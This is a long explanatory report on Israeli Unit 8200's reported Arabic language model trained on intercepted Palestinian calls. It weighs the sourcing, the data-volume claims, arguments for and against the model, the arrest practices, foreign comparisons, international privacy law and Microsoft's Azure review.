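# Unit 8200's Arabic language model trained on intercepted Palestinian communications

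## What was reported about the model, and on whose word

Unit 8200 is the signals intelligence unit of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), part of its Military Intelligence Directorate. On 6 March 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian reported that the unit was building a large language model (LLM), the kind of program that runs ChatGPT, and training it on intercepted phone calls, text messages and other communications of Palestinians in the occupied territories. Their joint investigation, published in English as +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, relies largely on anonymous sources, and the IDF did not answer the reporters' specific questions. Almost every detail about the model is therefore a claim whose reliability depends on who made it.

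### The calls, and what a model does with them

Israel controls Palestinian telecommunications infrastructure and has long used that control to intercept phone calls, according to a report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a group that tracks the conduct of companies. According to the same report, which covers the unit's use of Microsoft's cloud, a system that stores a vast number of calls every day dates to 2022. A man the London Review of Books calls David recalled spending hours listening to ordinary people with no connection to militant groups.

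An LLM is trained to predict the next piece of a text. Engineers split a huge body of text into words or parts of words. Given a run of these pieces, the program assigns a probability to each candidate for the next one. A training routine then compares the prediction with the piece that followed and adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the right answer would have scored a little higher. After billions of these corrections, the parameters capture vocabulary, grammar and a good deal about the subjects discussed in the text. Further training on questions paired with good answers turns the program into a chatbot. Phone calls must first be transcribed, by a person or by software, because the model takes text as input.

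Training on a single call mostly just shifts the model's parameters slightly. The model may memorise a phrase that recurs often, but an officer who asked it what a certain man told his brother last Tuesday would get a guess. A dependable answer requires retrieval, in which a search program finds the relevant calls and messages in stored records and passes them to the model, which uses them to write its answer. A communication can be used for training or retrieval without being used for both. A teenager's chat may help teach the model Hebron slang even if no officer ever asks about the teenager, and an officer can query this morning's calls even if training ended months ago.

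The joint investigation's sources said that a key benefit for the army would be quick answers to questions about specific individuals. Ori Goshen, co-chief executive of the Israeli language-model company AI21 Labs, told the reporters that the main attraction for an intelligence agency is being able to combine data from scattered sources, so an officer could ask, for example, whether two people had ever met. Noah Sylvia (2025), an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, writes that the unit trains the model on conversations and analysts can then ask it about particular people, which makes the surveillance data easier to search. None of these accounts explains how the unit would connect the model to its archive.

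### From ChatGPT's release to late 2024

The history comes mainly from a 2024 lecture at DefenseML, a conference in Tel Aviv, by Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an officer who presented himself as the project's lead. Few people noticed the lecture until the joint investigation quoted it. Sayedoff said that when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the army set up an intelligence team to find out what generative AI could do for it. The first hope was that AI agents would read all of Israel's intelligence every five minutes and predict the next terrorist.

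The team made little progress at first. OpenAI turned down Unit 8200's request for direct access to its model and would not let the unit run it on an internal, offline system. Goshen said an intelligence agency cannot work through a public service like ChatGPT, so it has to run AI on an isolated network. The army later bought access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud, as +972 and Local Call had reported in an earlier investigation. Fortune (2025) covered the Israeli military's use of American commercial models two weeks before the joint investigation appeared. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Fortune that this was the first confirmation that commercial AI models were being directly used in warfare.

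Buying access did not solve the language problem. Arabic speakers write news, books and official letters in standard Arabic, but talk in regional dialects with their own vocabulary and grammar. For example, "I want" is *biddi* in Palestinian dialect and *urid* in standard Arabic. Sayedoff said that existing models could process only standard Arabic. That is probably too strong, since people also type in dialect on social media, and the web data used to train models included some of it. An anonymous source said the problem was quantity, because people don't put transcripts of conversations or WhatsApp chats online in the amounts that training needs. The directorate concluded that it would have to build its own model "on the dialects that hate us," as Sayedoff put it.

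By this account, the turning point was the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, when the army called up many reservists, including language-model specialists who worked at Google, Meta and Microsoft. Goshen confirmed under his own name that employees of AI21 Labs took part in the project during their reserve duty. *The technology at the centre of the NAZA storm* (Elisha Ben Kimon, 2026), a Hebrew article on the news site Ynet, gives a similar account and names the same three American companies. It adds that a centre in the unit called "the Studio" matched experts with AI projects. The article relies partly on The New York Times, so it is only weak corroboration.

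In reply to the joint investigation, Google said it has employees who do reserve duty in various countries, and that their work there "is not connected to Google." It did not say whether any of them worked on the model. Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI declined to comment.

The unit was still training the model in the second half of 2024. One security source gave an example of the training material: someone phones a friend and says to come outside because they are waiting by the school. The source said the call has no intelligence value, but for a model like this "it's gold". A language model learns by predicting each word, so it can learn as much dialect from a sentence about a school gate as from one about a rifle. It can learn greetings, clipped verbs, borrowed Hebrew words and sudden changes of subject only from people talking. Suspicious calls are also rare, so a model trained only on them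 would have too little to learn from and would handle poorly the ordinary talk that presumably fills most of the archive.

### Who vouches for which claim

The evidence is uneven, and the best-known number has the weakest support.

| Claim | Who made it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The model exists | Three anonymous Israeli security sources; Sayedoff in public; Goshen by name | Strong. Two named people agree with the anonymous ones |
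| The training data include intercepts | Anonymous sources; Sayedoff spoke of "intelligence information" | Fairly strong, though nobody has published a breakdown of the data |
| OpenAI refused direct access | +972 Magazine, in its account of Sayedoff's team | Moderate. OpenAI would not comment |
| Reservists from Google, Meta and Microsoft helped | +972 Magazine, partly from a security source | Moderate. Only AI21 Labs has confirmed that its own staff took part |
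| Training continued in late 2024 | +972 Magazine, without naming a particular source | Moderate |
| The data came to 100 billion words | One anonymous source | Weak |

Sayedoff's lecture is the strongest evidence because he spoke publicly as an insider, before any reporter had asked him to confirm anything, though it is still a conference talk. His statement "We sought to create the largest dataset possible" describes an aim, and his phrase about collecting all the data Israel "has ever had in Arabic" reads more like a boast than an inventory. He also spoke of "psychotic amounts" of intelligence information, which suggests a large scale but gives no figure.

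The anonymous sources are harder to weigh. +972 Magazine cites three who confirmed that the model exists, and elsewhere attributes particular points to "one source", "two sources" or "several sources". Readers cannot tell whether these are the same people, so one person may be behind several of the claims. Later coverage does not necessarily add new sources. The Jerusalem Post retold the joint investigation but included a detail missing from +972's English text, that the unit trained the model on Lebanese dialects as well as Palestinian Arabic.

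### Testing the 100 billion words

According to the single source, the unit trained its chatbot on 100 billion words of Arabic. +972 adds that the unit obtained them "in part" through surveillance of Palestinians. Elsewhere the article describes the unit's dataset as "millions of conversations", which is hard to reconcile with 100 billion words.

If people on the phone speak 150 words a minute, 100 billion words is about 11 million hours of speech, or 222 million three-minute calls. One million such calls would supply less than half of one per cent of the words, and ten million would supply 4.5 per cent. Even fifty million, a generous reading of "millions", would leave more than three-quarters of the words to come from somewhere else. The assumed speed is probably too high, because written Arabic attaches "the", "and" and many prepositions to the word that follows, so a minute of talk yields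 fewer words than in English. At 100 words a minute, the total rises to 333 million calls.

The unit could well hold 222 million calls. Roughly five and a half million Palestinians live in the West Bank and Gaza, so that is about 40 calls for each of them, which is not a lot over several years. But the calls would run to eleven million hours, or some 1,270 years of unbroken talk, far more than any team of human typists could transcribe. The joint investigation reports that the unit has smaller language models that transcribe spoken Arabic. If the unit used them to prepare the training text, their transcription errors went into the new model as well.

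There are several ways to close the gap between the two figures, and the reporting does not settle which is right:

- A "conversation" may be a long WhatsApp thread. Ten million threads of 10,000 words each would make up the whole 100 billion.
- The data may include Arabic text that nobody intercepted from Palestinians, such as newspapers, books, public posts or captured documents. Sayedoff's description of the dataset would cover all of these.
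- Some of the intercepts may be Lebanese, as The Jerusalem Post's account suggests.
- The source may have counted the same text more than once, because engineers often run a model through its data several times. Or the source may have meant the pieces into which software cuts the text, which outnumber the words.

The second possibility seems the most likely to account for a large share, given the words "in part" and the usual practice of mixing specialised text with general text. Companies trained the leading public models of 2024 on trillions of words, so 100 billion is modest by comparison, though ample for teaching dialect to a model that already handles standard Arabic. +972 does not report whether Unit 8200 started from such a model. Describing all 100 billion words as intercepted goes beyond what the source said.

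### Whether anyone is using it

The reporters on the joint investigation could not tell whether the army had begun to use the model, or exactly how it would. The New York Times gave a different account in April 2025, citing three Israeli officers. They said the military built an Arabic model in the first months of the war and used the model's chatbot after Israel killed Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of the Lebanese group Hezbollah, in September 2024.

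The dates conflict less than they seem to, because developers usually train the next version of a language model while an earlier one is in use. A first version could date from the winter of 2023–24, with a chatbot in some use by September 2024 and training still under way in the second half of that year. The two accounts of the beginning are also compatible if the team of 2022 spent a year without success and the reservists then built something that worked. Use of the model after a killing in Beirut would also fit the report that the training data included Lebanese dialects.

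This reading assumes that both reports describe the same model, which is likely but unproven. Some of the three sources and three officers may be the same people, so they may not amount to six witnesses. The Times account is good evidence that the military had used the chatbot at least once by the autumn of 2024. It does not establish that the military used it routinely or to ask about individual Palestinians, which is the use the joint investigation's sources had in mind.

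The 2026 reporting on Israeli military AI does not clearly refer to the Arabic model. The closest candidate is a new, classified platform described by anonymous Israeli officials in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran's leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026). They said it searches data from Iran for clues to the movements of the country's leaders, in a campaign led by the Mossad spy agency and Unit 8200. The platform may share parts with the Arabic model, but the officials did not say so. Iran's main language is Persian, and the data come from sources such as street cameras and payment systems as well as calls. Omer Benjakob, who covers cybersecurity for the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, was more guarded when he spoke to NPR (2026) about the same war. He said Israel used, "or very likely used", advanced data-fusion techniques that a layperson would call AI.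 That description could cover systems with no language model.

Haaretz has reported that the AI infrastructure the IDF developed during the Gaza war is now a permanent platform, also used in Iran and Lebanon. The security company Cyberoo, which summarises that reporting, says the IDF confirmed it. The platform combines many kinds of data, including intercepted communications, so it could in principle draw on Unit 8200's work, but its developers are outside the unit. A software unit called Matzpen coordinates the work under Bina, an AI division the IDF set up in 2025, and adapts open-source models. Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, does not list Unit 8200 among the bodies the IDF merged into Bina. The Jerusalem Post places Matzpen in the Communications and Cyber Defense Command, whereas Unit 8200 answers to Military Intelligence.

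Bina also runs Genie, the easiest system to confuse with Unit 8200's model because journalists compare both to ChatGPT. Ynetnews' *Like ChatGPT, only secret* described Genie in 2025 as an internal chatbot on the IDF's operational cloud. By the 2026 war with Iran, Genie was helping to supply commanders with reports of events, according to Ynetnews' *Seconds that save lives*.

The most recent official comments came in September 2026, after the release of *NAZA*, a documentary co-directed by Yuval Abraham, the journalist who wrote the joint investigation. NPR's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026) reports that 24 anonymous Israeli soldiers and intelligence personnel talk about airstrikes in Gaza in the film. Security officials then told Ben Kimon that the military does use various algorithms to incriminate targets, with human checks before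 a strike. Their comments confirm that practice but add nothing to what is known about the Arabic model.

The joint investigation's sources said smaller language models were already in use in the West Bank to sort intercepts, translate spoken Arabic into Hebrew and search for keywords. Two sources said the army uses them to identify Palestinians who express anger at the occupation or a wish to attack soldiers or settlers. Commanders who know no Arabic can now read the raw material without waiting for Unit 8200's language centres.

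## The case for the model and the case against it

In 2025 four news organisations published answers from the IDF about its AI tools, but the IDF did not specifically defend the Arabic model in any of them. The case for the model therefore comes from those general answers, outside specialists, and Israeli agencies' public statements about other chatbots.

### What the IDF answered

The earliest answer, *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), is an Associated Press report on how the Israeli military uses commercial AI. It came out two weeks before the joint investigation. The other three answers followed in March and April.

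| Reply to | What the IDF said | What it declined to discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Associated Press (Mednick and colleagues) | AI tools produce more targets faster without losing accuracy, and have often helped to minimise civilian casualties. Analysts and senior officers examine the targets independently | Detailed questions about American commercial AI |
| +972 Magazine | Professionals lead a rigorous process to make intelligence as accurate as possible | All the specific questions, because the information is sensitive |
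| The Jerusalem Post | It uses a variety of tools to detect and suppress terrorist activity | Specific methods, including how it processes information |
| The New York Times | It is committed to using data technology lawfully and responsibly | Specific technologies, which are confidential |

The IDF's fullest reply, given to the Associated Press, is about how it chooses targets for strikes. The Jerusalem Post reprinted it in its story on the Arabic model, where readers could easily mistake it for a comment on the model. The Post also quotes the IDF on its "meticulous process" involving professional staff. This is probably a different translation of the statement given to +972, so it doesn't count as a separate assurance.

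Officials have been a little more specific about human checks. In DT Next's *As Israel uses US-made AI models in war, concerns arise*, a longer version of the Associated Press story, they insist that several layers of people are always in the loop. Security officials told Ben Kimon that at least two people approve a target before a strike, first an intelligence officer and then an operations commander. None of these officials said who would check a chatbot's answer before soldiers arrest someone in the West Bank.

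### Why an intelligence agency would want it

Ori Goshen of AI21 Labs made the most concrete argument for such a tool, telling +972 Magazine that officers could ask it questions instead of using "primitive search tools."

Keyword search works badly on Palestinian phone calls because spoken dialect has no fixed spelling and friends often call a man by his eldest son's name. Suppose an officer wants to know whether Khaled has met a certain shopkeeper. In one call Khaled, whom everyone calls Abu Omar, says he is going to Nablus on Thursday. In another, the shopkeeper mentions that Abu Omar came by. A search for "Khaled" may find neither call. A system that retrieved both and identified Abu Omar as Khaled could infer that the two men had probably met. It would have to interpret casual dialect to do this, which is the reason for training a model on ordinary talk.

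Israeli officers already do a simpler version of this. An intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues that he uses Microsoft's Azure to find conversations between two people in a 50-page document. Azure can also find passages where people give each other directions, which the military then cross-checks with its own systems to work out locations. Goshen expects a language model to do much more. He said it could tell an officer at once whether a person had ever committed a particular act, and could generate lists of suspects for arrest. He is not a neutral judge, because his company builds language models and its employees worked on this one. But he also volunteered the main weakness, that the answer often "makes no sense", and warned against relying on it blindly.

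Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who now does research at the University of Oxford, told the reporters that an analyst with a tool like ChatGPT could potentially detect threats that people would miss, even before they arise. An analyst can read only a small share of what the unit collects, and the clues to an attack may be scattered across calls that different analysts read, or that nobody read. Rosen added that such a tool may also draw false connections, with serious consequences. The same ability that lets it connect remarks nobody had thought to link will sometimes lead it to connect unrelated ones.

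Hadas Lorber heads an institute for responsible AI at the Holon Institute of Technology in Israel and used to work at the country's National Security Council. She told The New York Times that the urgency of the wartime crisis sped up innovation, much of it based on AI, and gave Israel advantages that proved critical in combat. On this view, an army would be failing the people it protects if it left useful intelligence unread after an attack in which militants killed about 1,200 people and seized more than 250 hostages. Lorber was speaking of wartime AI in general, and she also said that the technology raises serious ethical questions and that people should make the final decisions.

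### What Israeli agencies say about their other chatbots

The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, announced its own generative AI platform almost two years before the joint investigation. According to news reports collected in Tel Aviv University's *Press Kit* (2023), Ronen Bar, then the service's director, told the university's Cyber Week conference that AI flags anomalies in surveillance data and helps to sort "endless" intelligence. He said it has a secondary role in decisions, "like a partner at the table, a co-pilot", and that the service had used it to spot a "not-inconsequential number of threats".

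This is the closest thing to an official claim that AI applied to surveillance prevents attacks, but it is vague. Bar said the Shin Bet had foiled roughly 800 major attacks since January 2022, but did not say how many AI had helped to find, or whether the chatbot had found any. He also asked that Israel's future AI rules include a review of the laws on the Shin Bet, which suggests he thought the existing laws were not quite suited to AI.

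The IDF has been more open about Genie, its chatbot for commanders. A commander can ask, for example, which unit first raided Gaza's Al-Shifa Hospital, and Genie retrieves the answer from the military's operational records. Captain D., who leads the team that built it, told Ynetnews that accuracy is the biggest challenge in AI. To address this, his team made Genie answer only from approved sources and give references, so that a commander can look up the record behind an answer. He said Genie "doesn't replace human judgment", and in 2025 its developers still called it a trial version, not yet fully trusted for decisions.

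Supporters of the Arabic model can point to Genie as evidence that the IDF knows how language models fail and designs its tools to account for those failures. Critics can respond that Genie's developers connected open-source models to the military's data, so they did not have to train a model from scratch on anyone's phone calls. Critics can also note that a commander who gets a wrong answer about an Israeli unit can ask the unit, while a Palestinian who is the subject of a wrong answer will probably never see it and so cannot correct it.

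### The objection to using these conversations at all

Zach Campbell, a senior technology researcher at Human Rights Watch, objects to the model regardless of its accuracy. He told +972 Magazine that the training material is highly personal and comes from people "who are not suspected of any crime", yet it goes into a tool that could later help to establish suspicion. In ordinary police work, suspicion comes first and justifies listening to someone's calls, whereas the unit listens to everyone. The Jerusalem Post quotes Campbell calling the model "invasive and incompatible with human rights".

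A defender could reply that training has almost no effect on any one speaker, since no officer need ever read the call. That is a fair point about training alone, but a weaker defence of the whole system, because the sources expect officers to question the model about individuals, which would mean looking up their stored calls. The model would then help officers search for the same people whose speech it learned dialect from.

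Campbell also called language models "guessing machines" whose guesses could end up incriminating someone. He said their mistakes are inherent to how they work, and that people who use such tools without having built them tend to trust them more.

Nadim Nashif, director of the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh, objects mainly to Israel's power over Palestinians. He told the reporters that Palestinians have become "subjects in Israel's laboratory", and that Israel uses these technologies to dominate a people and control their lives. His objection would stand even if Unit 8200 deleted names or left out calls between relatives, changes that might satisfy someone who objects only to the loss of privacy. Palestinians in the West Bank would still live under an army that they did not elect and that can listen to them whenever it likes.

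7amleh has since published longer versions of this argument. Bishara, in *From Settler Colonialism and the Remote-Control Occupation*, writes that Palestinians have become "hyper-visible as data subjects yet politically invisible". Bishara also says the Arabic model automates threat analysis and generates arrest lists. That goes further than the joint investigation, in which Goshen said only that such tools could produce lists. In the same book, Sarah Fathallah argues that interception turns speaking into "an act of capture", since the army can treat anything a Palestinian says as potential evidence. Fathallah based the account on public sources and calls it partial.

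The best support for Nashif comes from an Israeli intelligence source who had followed the army's language models for years. The IDF told The Jerusalem Post that its tools are for detecting and suppressing terrorism, but the source told +972 Magazine that they are "not just about preventing shooting attacks". With the same data, the source said, "I can track human rights activists", and also monitor Palestinian construction in Area C, the part of the West Bank where Palestinians need Israel's permission to build. This is one anonymous person's account of what the tools make possible, and the source cited no case of the army using the Arabic model this way. But a written policy limiting the model to counterterrorism would not remove the ability to use it for other purposes, and outsiders could not tell whether the unit was following the policy.

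### The number of arrests

Israeli intelligence sources raised a different objection. They told the reporters that the most pressing problem in the West Bank is the vast number of arrests that language models make possible, not necessarily the models' accuracy.

The smaller models already in use show how this happens. One source described a model that scans data for Palestinians whose words indicate "troublemaking". The army has also used models to predict who might throw stones during operations meant to "demonstrate presence", in which soldiers go from house to house along a street, making arrests and intimidating residents. The models produce growing lists of suspects in every Palestinian locality, and commanders pick names from them. One source said the only reason for the arrests is sometimes that a division commander wants 100 a month. Several sources said vague suspicion is often enough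 for administrative detention, which is imprisonment without charge on undisclosed evidence.

Better software would not help, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that in an area of 100,000 people, one in twenty says something on the phone in a year that an officer could call troublemaking. If a model finds half of those 5,000 people, the commander has 2,500 names, enough for just over two years at 100 arrests a month. If engineers improve the model until it finds all of them and never flags anyone wrongly, the commander has enough names for more than four years. The improvement has only made more people available for arrest, even though everyone on the longer list did say the words.

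The shortage of Arabic speakers limited how many names reached commanders when a soldier had to listen to and translate each call first. Automatic translation and sorting remove much of that limit, and a chatbot that answers questions about any individual could remove more of it. The army could meet the objection only by demanding stronger grounds for arrests or making fewer of them.

The IDF's published replies do not address this. In them, the army promises accuracy, which helps people whose words a program might misinterpret but does not protect those correctly identified as complaining about soldiers. The army could argue that more arrests mean fewer attacks, but it would need to show how many of the people it arrested were planning violence. The sources say that language models and mass surveillance have significantly increased the frequency of arrests, but the joint investigation gives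 no figures for this.

### American and British tools

Other intelligence agencies are building chatbots too, and these differ most clearly from Unit 8200's model in their data. The CIA's known tool, Osiris, works on open-source material, which is public or for sale. Jennifer Ewbank, a deputy director of the CIA until early 2024, describes it in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2024) as a language model that summarises this material and answers questions about it through a chatbot. She stresses that it helps specialists make sense of large volumes of information and does not write the agency's analysis.

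Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's chief technology officer, said in *Ex-tech CEO who now manages AI for the CIA* (Bajak, 2024) that Osiris was the only one of the agency's widely used large language models that it had disclosed. Ewbank expects future models to combine satellite imagery, intercepted signals and reports from human sources, so the American restriction to public data may be temporary, and it may not hold even now. Mulchandani said the CIA keeps some of its data apart for legal reasons, and its engineers have to connect their systems without breaking that separation. Nobody has reported a similar restraint at Unit 8200. He also said that analysts must be able to explain the data they cite and how they reached their conclusions.

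British agencies are closer to the Israeli case. According to Computer Weekly, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, confirmed in 2026 that it is building the most advanced AI into its algorithms for analysing the data it collects. The uses include translating foreign languages and finding rare items in huge datasets. GCHQ intercepts communications, so some of that data is presumably private conversation. The director did not say whether GCHQ trains language models on it.

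Britain's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* created a separate category for bulk datasets in which people could have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. Phone calls between friends are very unlikely to qualify. The campaign group Privacy International warns in its *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice* that the draft codes under the Act leave room for arbitrary use and that the regime may still violate the right to privacy.

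Former British and American security officials told +972 Magazine that Israel takes greater risks than their countries do when it brings AI into intelligence analysis. According to The Jerusalem Post, a former Western spy chief said that Israel's use of Palestinian communications lets it apply AI in ways "that would not be acceptable" elsewhere. These people know the work, but they are anonymous, gave no examples in the published accounts, and may favor the agencies they used to serve. The public record supports their claim, since no American or British official has described training a chatbot on the private calls of a population under military rule.

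The two sides still disagree about whether an army may build and run such a tool using the private conversations of people it does not suspect, and whether the tool's users catch its errors before those errors harm someone. Evidence can help to settle both disputes.

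## Whether private conversations may be collected and used this way

According to the reporting, Unit 8200 records Palestinians' phone calls and trains a language model on them, and its officers may then use the model's answers against someone. Each of these acts needs its own justification. A good reason to record a suspect's calls doesn't justify training a model on everyone's, and relying on the model's answers could help put the wrong person in prison even if the training material was lawful.

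### Which rules apply

The main privacy rule is Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which Israel ratified in 1991. It forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with a person's privacy, family, home or correspondence. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, interprets this as requiring interference to meet three tests. It must have a basis in a law that specifies in detail when officials may interfere. It must be necessary in the particular case, so a state should use milder means if they would achieve the same result. It must also be proportionate to its aim. In its General Comment 16 of 1988, the committee also said that officials should decide on interference case by case, which is hard to reconcile with recording a whole population.

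Governments may suspend some Covenant rights in an emergency if they notify the UN. Israel gave notice when it ratified the Covenant, but for Article 9, on liberty and detention, not Article 17.

Israel says the Covenant does not bind it in the occupied territories. Article 2 obliges a state to protect people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", and Israel argues that the West Bank and Gaza lie outside its territory and are governed by the law of armed conflict instead. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in 2004 and again in its advisory opinion of 19 July 2024, holding that the Covenant covers what a state does when it exercises jurisdiction abroad, particularly in occupied territory. Advisory opinions are not binding in the way judgments are, and the court did not rule on phone interception or consider Israel's conduct in Gaza after the attack of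 7 October 2023. But the reported arrests are in the West Bank, where Article 17 clearly applies under the court's reading.

Israel also disputes that the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 formally applies in the territories, though it says it respects its humanitarian provisions. Article 27 entitles civilians to respect for their honour and family rights, but lets an occupying power take the "measures of control and security" that the war makes necessary. Article 78 lets the occupying power intern people for "imperative reasons of security", but neither article mentions interception.

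### Recording everyone

The best case for bulk collection starts from an occupier's duties. The Hague Regulations of 1907 require an occupier to maintain public order and safety, and they permit armies to gather information about an enemy. People who plan attacks in the West Bank live among civilians and use ordinary phones, and the army often learns their names only afterwards. If it has recorded everyone, it can go back and find out who helped them. Listening is also milder than a curfew or a house raid. Even the European Court of Human Rights, which has the most developed case law on the subject, accepted in *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021) that states may intercept communications in bulk to protect national security. The court has no jurisdiction over Israel, but Israel could fairly cite the ruling.

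This is a good argument for some interception, but not for the system the sources describe. The European Court of Human Rights accepted bulk interception only with safeguards at every stage, beginning with approval by a body independent of the government. It ruled against Britain partly because British law did not require that approval. The Israeli army has not published any comparable rules for Unit 8200.

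The army would also have to explain why it needs everyone's calls. Fathallah's *Captive Voices* (2026), a chapter on voice surveillance in 7amleh's book, collects most of the published reporting. Before Unit 8200 moved its recordings to a commercial cloud, it kept the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it had already marked as suspects. The army could argue that 7 October showed that a list of known suspects is of little use, but the cloud system had been running since 2022 and did not prevent the attack. This is weak evidence against the cloud system, because it concentrated on the West Bank at first and expanded to Gaza later. Still, nobody has published evidence that recording the whole population stopped attacks that the narrower system would have missed.

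Collecting private conversations does harm even if no officer ever plays a recording. Fathallah cites a hospital administrator in Gaza who avoids phoning his brother in case the brother asks whether anyone fired rockets nearby, or whether Israeli troops have arrived. Someone listening could misread the question, so the two men go without information that might keep them safe.

The length of the occupation further weakens the army's case. The Geneva Convention limits security measures to those a war requires, and Israel has held the West Bank since 1967. The International Court of Justice found in its 2024 opinion that Israel's continued presence in the territories is unlawful and must end as rapidly as possible. An occupier in that position may still protect people from attack, but it has little justification for keeping an open-ended archive of the population's phone calls. On the public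 evidence, the collection very probably violates Article 17.

### The calls on Microsoft's cloud

The best evidence of the scale of collection comes from the dispute over Microsoft's Azure cloud. In May 2025, after complaints from employees and the public, Microsoft (2025) said that internal and external reviews had found "no evidence to date" that the Israeli military had used Azure or its AI tools to target or harm people in Gaza. The company added that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

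On 6 August The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian calls a day in a separate, customised area of Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. They relied on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli military intelligence, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Microsoft said its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had not known what kind of data the unit planned to store.

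The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* excerpts reporting that the unit reacted faster than the company and appears to have moved the recordings out of a Dutch data centre within days. In the same reporting, intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Neither the IDF nor Amazon responded to a request for comment.

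On 15 August Microsoft said its standard terms prohibited storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians, and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting "elements of The Guardian's reporting", including on the defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a ministry unit that Smith did not name. The recordings had apparently been moved off Microsoft's servers by then, so the unit probably still had them.

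Smith did not go as far as some of the coverage. AP News' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) reported that the review had determined that the military was using Microsoft's products to help carry out mass surveillance. The investigators examined Microsoft's own business records and did not open the ministry's files, because the company does not look at customers' content in such inquiries. Microsoft has therefore confirmed the use of its storage and AI services, but the evidence that the files were phone calls still comes from the journalists' documents and sources.

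In October 2025, Human Rights Watch published a letter in which it, Amnesty International, Access Now and other groups asked Microsoft to suspend all business contributing to grave abuses by the Israeli military and government (*Microsoft should avoid contributing to rights abuses*, 2025). Fathallah recounts that human rights proposals won more than a quarter of the votes at Microsoft's shareholder meeting that December.

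The inquiry ended on 4 June 2026, as Davies and Abraham reported in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (2026). Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* said that the findings had not changed since September and that the company had given the ministry a chance to show it had used the disabled services within the rules. Microsoft promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, closer scrutiny of employees with foreign security clearances, and a channel for anonymous complaints. It still supplies the ministry with software, cloud services and AI, including language translation. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* notes that the company did not mention the staff who had left Microsoft Israel.

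On 7 December 2026, two advocacy groups filed a privacy complaint against Microsoft in the Netherlands. The complaint concerns an Israeli government app that Palestinians use, according to i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026), so it is separate from the recorded calls. The same day, a coalition of legal groups warned the company for a second time that its contracts may contribute to violations of international law, according to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026).

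Fathallah cites 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Dutch data centre by July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though a later report by the same journalists put the volume at up to 8,000 terabytes. Two hundred million hours would be about 36 hours for each of five and a half million Palestinians, and about 18 times the speech needed to supply the reported 100 billion words of training data.

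The larger figure, 200 million hours, does not fit well with the claim that the unit usually kept calls for about a month. Arab News' *Israel's Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud* (2025) quotes the slogan "a million calls an hour" in its headline. At that rate, if each call lasted three minutes, the unit would need five and a half months to record 200 million hours. Either it kept many calls for much longer than a month, which intelligence sources said it could do when needed, or a good part of the data was not calls.

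None of this shows that Unit 8200 trained its model on Azure. Neither Microsoft nor the journalists' sources have said so, and Ori Goshen's point that an intelligence agency has to run AI on an isolated network suggests that the unit used its own machines. It would not have needed cloud storage for the text, since 100 billion words of Arabic take up roughly one terabyte, which fits on a single disk. The military has used Azure to transcribe and translate calls, and it is more plausible that some of those transcripts ended up in the training data, but nobody has reported that they did.

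### Training a model on the recordings

No treaty specifically addresses training a language model on intercepts, and no international court has ruled on it. The states that drafted the Covenant and the Geneva Conventions could not have foreseen the question, and newer laws on AI mostly do not cover it. The European Union's AI Act exempts military systems, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which Israel signed in 2024, excludes national defence.

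A lawyer therefore has to argue from general rules. The most useful is in the Human Rights Committee's General Comment 16. It says that the law must regulate how authorities gather and hold personal information on computers, and that nobody may ever use such information for purposes incompatible with the Covenant. On that reading, the unit would need legal authority to keep and reuse a call as well as to record it.

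The army could answer that training is the mildest of the three acts, because it already has the recordings and the model retains little about any one speaker. A model that interprets dialect correctly might protect people if it keeps an officer from mistaking a joke for a threat.

Training a language model changes which calls are worth keeping. An agency that wants only intelligence has no use for small talk, so it would lose nothing under a rule requiring it to delete irrelevant material. Once it also wants training data, it has a reason to record and keep everything. Fathallah argues that the amount of training data suggests that calls are kept for far longer than a month. That doesn't quite follow, because the unit could transcribe a call, delete the audio and keep the text. But keeping the transcript permanently is hardly better for the person on the phone than keeping the recording.

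It is harder to judge whether the unit needed the calls. Linguists have recorded Levantine phone conversations with the speakers' consent, but their collections run to hundreds of hours, and the unit wanted millions. It also had an alternative in OpenAI's models, which the army began buying through Azure in August 2023. According to documents that +972 Magazine obtained and Fathallah summarises, GPT-4 accounted for a quarter of the army's use of Azure's AI services, and translation for about half of average monthly use. OpenAI said it had no partnership with the Israeli military.

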